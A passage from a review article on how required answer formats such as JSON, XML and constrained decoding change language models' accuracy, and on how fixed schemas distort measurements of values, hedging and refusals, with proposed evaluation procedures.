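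GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML, an exception to the small average effect of decoding. Enforced JSON did not hurt its accuracy. With XML, its answers became much shorter, and some contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

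### How answers change under a format

In the open-weight models, 24.1% of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong when the prompt asked for a structure, and 25.9% when the software also enforced it. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 to 6 points, so many answers must have changed from wrong to right. The sampling setting allowed considerable randomness, so some answers would also have changed on a second free-form attempt.

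The changes were most common where the format greatly altered an answer's length. Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Where the length changed most, in either direction, more than 40% of correct answers became wrong. The pattern was nearly the same with and without constrained decoding, which supports the view that the effect begins with the prompt.

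One explanation for the errors is that the models left out reasoning they needed. But hard questions also tend to get longer free-form answers, which leaves more to cut, and models get hard questions wrong more often in any format. So the link between shortening and errors doesn't prove that shortening caused the errors. The next section covers methods that let a model reason before it formats its answer, which test more directly whether missing reasoning is the cause.

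Lee and colleagues also examined the cases where structure seemed to help. On the science questions, SmolLM3-3B scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so restricting it to valid answers could raise its score without better reasoning. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B left 16% of the logic puzzles unsolved and guessed the answers, which a required reasoning field prevented. Excluding those guesses eliminated or reversed three of the model's four apparent gains from structure.

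The gains of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on logic puzzles look more genuine. In a sample of 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was correct, most free-form failures were reasoning errors, not extraction errors. The template seems to have helped these models work through the constraints in order. Neither model showed a similar benefit across the other two benchmarks.

### Hard mathematics and spare capacity

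Fan argues that a format does the most harm when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do. His main comparison used the heavy JSON schema and the long prose prompt described in the section on format instructions. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 100 competition problems of the hardest level, averaged over three runs.

| Model | One-line prose prompt | Long prose prompt | Heavy JSON schema |
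|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's accuracy was 36 points lower with JSON than with the one-line prompt. About 8 of those points were lost because of the extra content, and the other 28 were lost only when the model had to write that content as JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, about 9 from the content and 19 from the format. A researcher who compared JSON only with the one-line prompt would have attributed the whole loss to the format.

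The long prose prompt is an imperfect control for the JSON prompt. It was about 500 characters shorter, and it still required seven labelled sections, though not in a form that a program could parse. The 28- and 19-point differences are therefore between two demanding prompts and don't isolate the effect of JSON syntax.

The table shows no loss for Sonnet, but this result is uncertain because Sonnet scored much lower in the later runs with the heavy schema.

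On 100 grade-school problems, requiring JSON changed accuracy by no more than 4 points for any of the four models, and none of the changes was significant. Yuan and colleagues also found little effect on easy questions for GPT-4o. The effect varied by subject. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on tracking shuffled objects, while Haiku gained 15 on law questions and lost 13 on physics. The schema for law and physics had an extra field for analysing each option, so the gain in law may come from that analysis rather than from JSON.

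To explain the pattern, Fan proposes that models have a limited capacity that reasoning and formatting must share, so tracking brackets, field names and quotation marks leaves less for the mathematics. He tested this by fitting a statistical model to 4,772 results, estimating each language model's capacity from its free-form accuracy on other benchmarks. Models with lower estimated capacity lost significantly more accuracy when they had to answer in JSON.

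Free-form accuracy doesn't explain why Sonnet and Haiku differ, however, because they were almost equally accurate on the hard problems. Fan therefore points to efficiency. On the problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so Haiku had much less room left for the schema. Efficiency is a good explanation for answers that run out of tokens, but it is less useful as a general measure of capacity because it doesn't show what formatting competes with when there are tokens to spare.

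Most of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, as the earlier results with a higher token limit showed. Of the 49 JSON answers that were cut off, 45 were wrong. Fan reports no extraction failures, but that doesn't mean the model finished every answer, because his scorer took the last number in the text when it found no final-answer field. That field came last in the schema, so in an unfinished object the scorer probably took a number from the working.

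This also affects his error analysis, because some of the 20 Haiku failures (out of 35) that he classified as omitted reasoning were probably unfinished answers. The GPT-4o-mini result supports the idea of shared capacity more strongly, since that model never reached the limit and still lost 28 points.

The Opus 4.7 results suggest that JSON may also make a stronger model less accurate, but they don't establish it. Opus solved 10 AIME problems only in free form and 3 only in JSON. For graduate science questions, the counts were 17 and 9 (p = 0.169). Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose this combination after seeing the results and calls it exploratory. Adding the HLE problems raises p to 0.17. The results are still a reason to test strong models on hard questions.

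### The disagreement over Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in JSON on competition mathematics, while Fan found a loss of 36 points on problems from the same collection. The first row below is from Lee and colleagues' ten-model study, and the other three are from Fan, including his results with a lighter schema and a higher token limit.

| Problems | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON | Change in points |
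|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of mixed difficulty | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% | +1.1 |
| 100 of the hardest level | Reasoning and answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% | +4.3 |
| 100 of the hardest level | Heavy | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% | −36.2 |
| 100 of the hardest level | Heavy | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% | −4.7 |

Problem difficulty explains little of the disagreement. Haiku's free-form accuracy was similar on both sets of problems, and the short schema did not reduce it even on the hardest ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when the long schema was combined with the low token limit. The long schema required Haiku to restate the problem, list every value and check every step before filling in the final answer, and under the low limit half of its answers ended before that field.

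A gap of 4.7 points remains at the higher limit. In a single run of 100 problems, even a split of 5 to 0 would give p = 0.06, so this gap could be chance. It could also be a small but real drop in accuracy caused by the heavy schema, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Haiku 4.5 can answer in a simple JSON object without losing accuracy, but it can fail badly when a long schema uses up its tokens. Neither the 36-point loss nor the absence of a loss should be generalized to all formats. A report of a format effect should include the schema, the token limit and the number of answers that reached that limit.

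### Newer models and open questions

Opus 4.7 is the most capable model in these accuracy comparisons, but Anthropic has since released stronger ones, and the results can't be assumed to hold for them. The general trend is encouraging, since o3 and three of the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy. However, GPT-5.4 nano's failure with enforced XML shows that a newer model can do worse in a particular setting.

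Testing stronger models also requires harder questions. If a model solves 99% of the problems in free form, JSON can barely raise its accuracy, and a small loss is hard to confirm. If the model solves very few, JSON can barely lower its accuracy. Fan expects the largest effects on problems that a model solves 50–70% of the time, and found no public mathematics benchmark in that range for Opus 4.7. A researcher could build one by running many problems several times each in free form and keeping those with mixed results. The comparison then needs new free-form runs, because reusing the runs that selected the problems would bias the baseline.

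Accuracy also doesn't reflect some changes in what models answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated a set of questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the reply in a data format instead of prose. It measured surprisal, which is higher for less common answers. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, roughly equivalent to an answer's probability rising from 29% to 33%.

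Six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, and all six moved towards the most common answers. The model whose prose answers were most unusual changed most, by 1.31 bits. An accuracy test would have found no difference between the formats, since any tree is a correct answer.

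## Answering first and formatting afterwards

If a required format lowers accuracy by cutting reasoning short, a model that finishes its answer before formatting it should lose less accuracy. Experiments with several methods mostly support this. One method also lets alignment researchers score free-form answers without changing them, although converting the answers can introduce new errors.

### What the model conditions on

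In two-pass elicitation, the model first answers the question without being told a format. In a second call, the same model or another one puts that answer into the schema. A reasoning model can separate the two stages within one call by working through the question in a hidden trace before it writes the formatted answer. A model can also be prompted to write prose followed by a JSON object in a single reply. Late-constraint decoders also produce prose and then an object, but they enforce the schema once the object begins.

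These methods differ in what the model conditions on, which is all the text that comes before a token and affects its probability.

| Method | Text before the reasoning or answer | Text before the object |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | Question | Question, finished answer and format instruction |
| Hidden reasoning | Question and format instruction | The same, plus the hidden reasoning |
| Prose, then JSON | Question and format instruction | The same, plus the prose |
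| Late constraint | Question and anything the prompt says about format | The same, plus the prose, with invalid tokens blocked |

Let *q* be the question, *f* the format instruction, *a* the free-form answer, *r* the hidden reasoning and *x* the object. Two passes and hidden reasoning then sample as follows:

$$a \sim p(a \mid q),\; x \sim p(x \mid q, a, f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r \sim p(r \mid q, f),\; x \sim p(x \mid q, r, f)$$

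With two passes, the format instruction *f* can't affect the answer, because the model finishes writing the answer before the instruction appears. The same is true of a late-constraint decoder if the prompt doesn't mention the schema. With hidden reasoning, the instruction is present from the start, so it can affect the answer, and the formatted object is the only visible answer.

### Two passes and hidden reasoning

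Lee and colleagues tested both methods on their six open-weight models, in 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format. Two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 percentage points. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. The table shows the results for each benchmark, which covers 24 combinations.

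| Benchmark | Improved by two passes | Improved by hidden reasoning | Worsened by hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Graduate science | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 13 | 13 | 8 |

Most of the 11 losses probably came from the reasoning rather than the format. On the logic puzzles, hidden reasoning lowered OLMo 3 7B's accuracy even in free form, from 69.3% to 51.7%, and OLMo 3.1 32B also did worse with it. A fairer test of the format's effect compares free-form and structured answers that both follow hidden reasoning. No model then lost more than about 3 points from structured answers on any benchmark, averaged over formats. The hidden reasoning was also mostly about the question, and at most 3% of its sentences mentioned the format.

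Two passes sometimes scored higher than the original free-form answers. For example, Qwen3-8B gained about 7 points on the science questions. A second call that only copied the first answer should not produce such a gain, unless the extractor had missed many correct answers. But the second call also had the question in its context, so the model may have filled in a missing answer or solved the problem again. That is useful in a product, but in an evaluation the object may not contain the model's original answer.

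The conversion prompt needs testing too. When Qwen3-8B converted its logic-puzzle answers to LaTeX, its accuracy was 36.3 points lower than in free form if the prompt gave only the schema, and 4.5 points higher if the prompt gave two examples instead. Lee and colleagues don't explain the drop.

Hidden reasoning did not help with writing. Qwen3-32B's quality rating fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards. With hidden reasoning and a single pass, the rating fell by 8.4 points. A model can solve a mathematics problem in its hidden reasoning, but if it plans an essay there, it still has to write the essay in LaTeX.

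### Prose and JSON in one reply

Fan asked models to solve hard mathematics problems in natural language, then restate the solution in JSON after a separator. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Free form | Heavy JSON schema | Prose, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |

Delayed formatting recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. However, the delayed object had only three top-level fields, so it was also much shorter than the heavy schema. Fan's medium schema is similar in size, and without a delay it gave 86.0% for Haiku and 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini in a separate batch. The shorter schema alone could explain Haiku's recovery, while GPT-4o-mini probably benefited from the delay as well.

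Fan's results with tools are more striking. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% with forced function calls, but 59%, almost its free-form score, when it could reason in one round and submit its answer through a tool in the next.

### Decoders that apply the schema late

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to let a model write before the constraint applies. A model that must choose immediately from a finite list of answers performs only a fixed number of layers of computation first. The paper proves that such a model can't solve certain problems in general, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of any size, unless two classes of problems widely believed to differ are the same. A model that can write out intermediate steps can solve them. The proof applies to a schema that allows only "yes" or "no", but not to one with an open-ended reasoning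 field.

The CRANE decoder lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`. It enforces the grammar from there to the closing marker, then lets the model write freely again. The paper tested nine models on word problems with variables in place of numbers. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unconstrained step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% both for unconstrained reasoning and for a grammar enforced from the start. Up to 12% of a model's answers still failed to parse, possibly because the model has to write the markers itself.

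In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model answer in free form until it generates the end-of-reply token. The software then intercepts that token and makes the model add a JSON object. The prose before the object is identical to the free-form answer, so any improvement over free form comes from reading the answer more reliably. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 62.7% when a program searched its prose for a phrase such as "answer is", and 88.8% when the program read the added object.

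Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.4% with the end-of-reply trigger alone, but 61.9% when any opening brace also started the constraint. The brace trigger interrupted the reasoning, perhaps because mathematical notation uses braces too.

Nguyen and colleagues report scores up to 32 points higher than CRANE's on the word problems with variables. The comparison is uneven because they graded their own outputs by hand and accepted different division and rounding operators as equivalent, while CRANE's scores came from an automatic check in the original study.

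Draft-conditioned decoding, proposed by Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, combines two passes with an enforced schema. The model writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the object with both the prompt and the draft in its context. The draft should make valid tokens more probable, so that the mask has less to remove. If α is the total probability of the tokens the mask allows at one step, the distortion at that step, measured as KL divergence, is

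$$\log \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

In the earlier business-plan example of masking, "yes" and "no" together had 50% of the probability, so the distortion was 0.69. If a draft ending "so yes, tell her" raised their combined share to 95%, the distortion would fall to 0.05.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the method with the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. Constrained decoding returned 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1, while decoding with a draft returned the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four datasets, drafts raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%, counting only answers that were both valid and correct. The schema in their example has only an answer field. With a schema that short, much of the gain may come from allowing any reasoning at all.

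### Keeping the natural answer

For alignment work, these results favour keeping the natural answer as the text to evaluate or train on, and converting only a copy for scoring. The format instruction then can't change the behaviour under study. If the schema turns out to lack a category, the researcher can convert the stored answers again without collecting new ones.

The labels can still be wrong. Let *c*(*k* | *q*, *a*) be the probability that the converter gives answer *a* the label *k*. The measured share of that label is

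$$\sum_a p(a \mid q)\, c(k \mid q, a)$$

Two passes protect *p* from the format, but any bias in *c* goes directly into the result. Suppose the model gives this answer to the business-plan question:

> Yes, I'd tell her, as long as she hasn't signed the lease. If she has, I'd say nothing unless she asks.

A converter with a yes-or-no schema will probably return `{"answer": "yes"}`. But the question doesn't mention whether she has signed, and the answer recommends silence if she has. A schema that includes "depends" allows the right label, though the converter may still be swayed by the opening "Yes". A more careful conversion prompt would be:

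```
Below are a question and an answer to it. Label the answer.
Do not answer the question yourself. Respond in this JSON format:
{"quote": "the words that decide the label, copied exactly",
 "answer": "yes, no, depends, decline or unclear"}
Use "depends" if a condition in the answer would reverse its advice.
Use "yes" or "no" if the conditions affect only timing or tone.
Use "decline" if the answer gives no advice.
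Use "unclear" if careful readers could disagree about the label.
```

The correct label here is "depends", and the deciding words are "If she has, I'd say nothing unless she asks". A program can check that the quotation appears in the answer, but not whether it supports the label.

The researcher should use the same converter for every model in a comparison. If each model converts its own answers, as in the late-constraint methods, a difference between models may come from the conversion. The researcher can also check that the converter doesn't substitute its own answer, for example by giving it the question with a handwritten answer that recommends keeping quiet and seeing whether it returns "no".

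### Auditing the converter

To audit the converter, the researcher compares its labels with human ones. Two people label a random sample of natural answers from each model, using the converter's definitions but without seeing its labels. They then discuss their disagreements and mark any answer they can't settle as "unclear".

Suppose people label 200 answers from one model and find none unclear. Each row of this invented example shows how the converter labelled the answers that people put in one category.

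| Human label | Converter: yes | Converter: no | Converter: depends | Converter: decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 88 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 90 |
| No | 1 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Depends | 24 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 60 |
| Decline | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |

The converter agrees with the human labels on 167 of the 200 answers (83.5%), but it turns 24 of the 60 hedged answers into "yes". As a result, the measured share of "yes" is 56.5% instead of 45%, and the share of "depends" is 18% instead of 30%.

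Such errors can also hide a difference between models. Suppose a second model's answers are 30% "yes", 10% "no" and 60% "depends". With the same error rates, the converter would label about 54% of them "yes". The real difference of 15 points between the two models would appear to be about 3.

The 40% error rate for hedged answers rests on only 60 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 52%. The researcher can narrow this interval by labelling more answers that contain words such as "if" or "unless", as long as the overall estimates give these extra cases less weight. If the researcher uses the disagreements to improve the conversion prompt, the new prompt needs testing on a fresh sample, because it was written to fix the errors found in the first one.

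### Costs and conversion errors

Two passes roughly double token use, according to Lee and colleagues, and the second call adds a delay. The delay matters in a live product but much less when a researcher is scoring stored answers. A smaller, cheaper model may also be able to do the conversion. Nguyen and colleagues' method adds only about 5 to 20 tokens and needs no second call, but the researcher has to control the decoder, which usually means running the model locally.

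Converters make mistakes even when the answer is clear. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a reply that ended in "$52,500" became "52" in the object, and one that ended in 0 became "30". Both original answers were wrong, but a converter could corrupt a correct answer in the same way. On a medical diagnosis task, Gemma 2 9B's measured accuracy was 22.9% with a separate model as the converter and 50.1% with the late constraint. Nguyen and colleagues found converters in the logs for that task that added conversational text around a correct diagnosis, which made the diagnosis harder to extract.

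A converter can also improve an answer. On the last-letters task, models often put spaces or hyphens between the letters, which made the answer wrong under exact matching. Some converters removed them, which made the answer correct. Whether that counts as a repair or an error depends on whether the task required the exact string.

Advice may have no single correct reading. If a model writes "I'd lean towards telling her, but you know her best", a converter without an "unclear" option has to either count that as "yes" or not. It will probably treat similar answers the same way, so over thousands of answers its choices will shift the total in one direction instead of cancelling out. Reporting the share of "unclear" answers separately shows how much of the result depends on these choices.

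## Measuring values and refusals when the answer format is fixed

Questions about values often have no right answer, whereas a mathematics problem has the same right answer in prose and in JSON. When asked about values, a model may weigh both sides, refuse, or object to the question, and each of these responses is part of the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. A schema with too few options pushes the model to give a different answer or causes these responses to be recorded as errors.

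In the earlier example of masking, a yes-or-no schema hid the qualifications in 60% of the answers to the business-plan question. It would also hide a reply in which the model asks why the user thinks the plan is weak.

### Hedging and refusal as results

Hedging and refusing are separate behaviours, and a model can do one often and the other rarely. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how often models declined to argue one side of a political issue, and how often they added hedges or counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3% of the time and volunteered opposing views 42% of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 7% and 27%. The paper doesn't treat volunteered counterarguments as a fault, since they largely reflect a developer's choice of style.

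Refusals also vary in content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the refusals of 16 models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro provided some alternative content in 67% of its refusals, while GPT-4o mostly refused without further comment. A schema with the value "decline" would record both the same way.

A model's refusal rate also depends on whether refusals are counted by conversation or by topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) held three conversations on each of 38 topics, with a different user persona in each. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 34 of the 114 conversations (29.8%), but it refused all three personas on only 3 topics (7.9%). The other 25 refusals were on topics where it answered at least one persona, so a count of topics refused for all three personas leaves them out.

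Dropping refusals can bias a comparison between models. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and plotted only the answers it could parse. It warns that the remaining models may be more likely to give confident forecasts. Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump, a difference that a table of valid answers would not show.

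### Forced and open answers about politics

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case against forced choice. They studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

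The researchers first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without requiring them to choose one. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. Most of the answers that the test counts as invalid therefore contained an argument about the proposition.

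Next, they compared multiple choice with open-ended writing in two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, using ten prompt wordings for each format. The open-ended prompts asked for a text about the proposition, such as a blog post, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human labels for 99% of the sampled Mistral texts and 100% of the sampled GPT-3.5 texts.

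GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most open-ended ones, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model did the reverse on any proposition. Rewording the multiple-choice prompt also produced contradictory answers, on 23 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. For Mistral, changing the format therefore reversed the usual answer on more propositions than rewording affected at all.

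The open-ended prompts changed the task as well as the answer format, since writing a blog post is different from stating an opinion. They also still included an instruction to take a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have written if they had been free to hedge. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so part of the effect may come from a tendency to tick "agree" or to write critical essays. Röttger and colleagues report that the open-ended answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian, but such a tendency could produce that shift without any change in political outlook.

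### Short choices and long arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether the same values guide a model's short choices and its long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The dataset labels each action with the values behind it, such as honesty or privacy, from a set of 301. In the short format, the model replied only "Action 1" or "Action 2".

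They used TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates the players in team games, to convert these choices into a score for each value. Each dilemma is a match between two teams of values, and the model's choice decides the winner. Every value starts with a score of 25, which rises when its team wins and falls when it loses.

TrueSkill calculates a team's strength as the sum of its members' scores, so the larger team is favored to win. In one of the paper's examples, a team of five values that included honesty beat a team of two, and honesty's score rose only from 25 to 25.013. In the next dilemma, honesty was on a team of three that beat a team of four, and its score rose to 29.465. The scores therefore depend partly on how many values the dataset lists for each action.

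In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma, with instructions to put the arguments for its preferred action first and to order them by its own values. GPT-4o then identified the arguments and assigned values to each. A value's score was the average position of the first argument that mentioned it, divided by the number of arguments and made negative so that earlier mentions scored higher. If honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments about the friend's business plan, and kindness in the seventh, they score −0.2 and −0.7 for that answer.

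The short-form and long-form scores correlated only weakly in five model families with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. Versions trained further to follow instructions or human preferences were only modestly more consistent. Among the long answers, scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from 5.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a model has different values in each format, because noise in either measure also lowers it. The standard formula is

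$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{short}}\, R_{\text{long}}}$$

where each *R* is a measure's reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If both reliabilities were 0.5, identical preferences would produce an observed correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang found that repeated long answers from OLMo 7B agreed poorly with one another, and suggest that this may explain its weak match with the short choices. The two scores also measure different things, since one reflects which side won and the other the order of arguments. The study is good evidence that a ranking of values from short choices doesn't predict which values come first in a long answer, but weaker evidence about why.

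### The limits of a neutral option

One remedy is to add a neutral answer to the schema. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when it asked about their preferences directly. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral, and a forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences.

Including a neutral option can change a study's main finding. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries. It consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but its answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale without one.

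*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of social bias. Letting models skip a question or say they preferred not to answer rarely changed their preferences by more than 5 percentage points. But this comparison covers only the answers that took a side. For example, a model might choose A over B 60% of the time when forced to pick, but with a neutral option choose A 12% of the time, B 8% and neither 80%. Its preference among the definite answers is still 60 to 40, but it no longer usually chooses A. The results should therefore include both the split among definite answers and the share of neutral ones.

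Models also don't always choose a neutral option when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave them selection problems with no solution and offered "none of the above" as an option. GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. No model chose it when a solution existed. On preference questions without a determined answer, multiple-choice and free-form results differed clearly in 39 of 79 comparisons. A low count of "depends" for the business-plan question could therefore mean that the model has a firm view or only that it rarely picks that kind of option.

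### Ways of generating survey answers

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents also have to choose an answer format. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models. Each prompt described a real survey participant, and the model had to predict that person's answer.

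The table shows five of the methods. The middle columns give the average change in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with reading the first token's probabilities. The last column shows how well the largest models' answers agreed when the options appeared in reverse order or with letters instead of full text, measured by Fleiss's κ, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2025 | Agreement (κ) |
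|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| JSON with one permitted option | +0.148 | +0.218 | 0.74 |
| JSON with reasoning, then an option | +0.138 | +0.196 | 0.69 |
| JSON with a probability for each option | +0.118 | +0.216 | 0.60 |
| Prose, which the same model then classifies | +0.127 | +0.184 | 0.76 |

Reading the first token was clearly the worst of the five methods, partly because it produced more invalid answers. The simple JSON object predicted votes slightly better than prose followed by classification, was about as stable, and needed far less computation. Asking for a probability for each option best matched the spread of answers within groups such as age brackets.

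These results favour fixed formats for predicting how people answer a questionnaire, probably because the human respondents also had to choose from a list. Ahnert and colleagues say that their aim differs from evaluating the model itself, and that whether their results apply to alignment studies has yet to be shown. A method that predicts German voters' answers well may still misrepresent what a model tells a user about her friend's business plan.

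Researchers can run the comparison on their own questions with the tool described in *QSTN* (2025). It gives a model one questionnaire and collects the answers in all three ways: as token probabilities, as restricted answers (optionally in JSON), and as open answers that a model classifies afterwards.

### How the options are presented

The way a prompt displays the options can also change the result, even when the required answer stays the same. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing. By varying the sure payment, they estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it valued the same as the gamble. For a risk-neutral model, this is about 10 tokens, the gamble's average payoff.

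Some versions of the prompt displayed the two options as a bulleted list, a table or a JSON object, but the model still answered with a letter. A separate test varied the answer format between multiple choice, JSON and free form. The table shows the largest difference in certainty equivalent, in tokens, for three kinds of change. Larger figures mean less stable choices.

| Model | Rewritten prompt | Order of options | Answer format |
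|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models, but it is the least stable by the paper's own measure. The first column combines changes in how the options are displayed with changes in wording and tone, and it leaves out the most variable fifth of the results, so it doesn't isolate the effect of displaying the options in JSON.

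Answer format had little effect on three of these models, but gambles are unusually favourable to stable choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff and choose the larger amount. In realistic scenarios, choices were less stable when the prompt didn't establish whether to maximize a quantity or show restraint. Advice to a friend is closer to those scenarios because no calculation could settle the answer.

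Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Its refusals also showed the most extreme presentation effect. In a scenario about an AI's autonomy, 89% of calls ended in refusal when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so they may be weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk. But they show how a developer's system would behave, and a table of risk attitudes that excludes Opus 5.5 would leave this out.

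Showing the options in both orders cancels out a preference for the first or second option, but not every answering habit. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared models' judgements of stories in several languages. When the questions were plainly worded, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no" regardless of the story. Wording the question in the negative reversed this bias in 19 of 48 combinations. Researchers who use yes-or-no answers should therefore vary the wording as well as the order.

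### The case for forced choice

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the Political Compass Test, concedes that fixed choices miss the richness of open answers but defends them as a consistent and tractable way to compare models on a large scale. The claim of tractability is sound, since a fixed answer takes a few tokens and needs no judge model.

Fixed-format questions are also easy to repeat. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each version of their question 50 times. Repeated forced choices can reveal indifference, because a model with no real preference may split its answers or follow the order of the options. This only works if the sampling setting allows some randomness. At the lowest setting, a model that gives "yes" 51% of the probability will normally answer "yes" every time.

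Some research questions require forced choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's moral judgements are transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. For this test, the model has to choose one item from each pair. *Mind the Gap* excluded neutral answers from its rankings for a similar reason. The resulting ranking describes how the model chooses when it takes a side, and the share of neutral answers shows how often it takes no side.

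Giving every model the same schema doesn't ensure that their answers are comparable, because some models hedge much more than others when they can. Under a forced choice, one model's answer may reflect a firm view while another's is a pick between options it doesn't clearly prefer. Forcing a choice can also reduce refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models refused more often in ordinary annotation tasks when the prompt did not force an answer.

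Fixed-format answers are more reliable for relative comparisons than for absolute rates. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the yes-or-no answers leaned towards "no", but their pattern across stories resembled the pattern in free sentences. The two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with ten wordings stayed on the libertarian left, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A forced choice may therefore show correctly that a model favours candour more in one situation than in another, but the percentage of "yes" answers is much less trustworthy.

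The strongest defence of fixed formats is that some deployed systems answer in schemas. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that interfaces and protocols, including forced-choice labels, shape the moral guidance that such systems give. If a moderation tool has to return "allow" or "remove", the forced answer is the behaviour that affects users, and an essay about the post would be the artificial test. But this defence justifies only the schema that the tool uses, and results from that schema don't show how the same model talks to people in a chat.

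### A procedure for value measurements

Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people use the model, checks with varied prompts, and claims limited to the setting tested. For a study like the one about the friend's business plan, this suggests five steps:

1. Decide which use the result is meant to describe. For a chat assistant, make free-form answers the standard. For software that reads a schema, use its actual schema and prompt.
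2. Include "depends" and "decline" in any schema written for research. If a deployed schema lacks them, test it unchanged and measure hedging separately.
3. Vary the order of the options and the wording of the question.
4. Count refusals before any retries. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political stance, resubmitted failed prompts up to five times but reported refusal rates from the first attempt.
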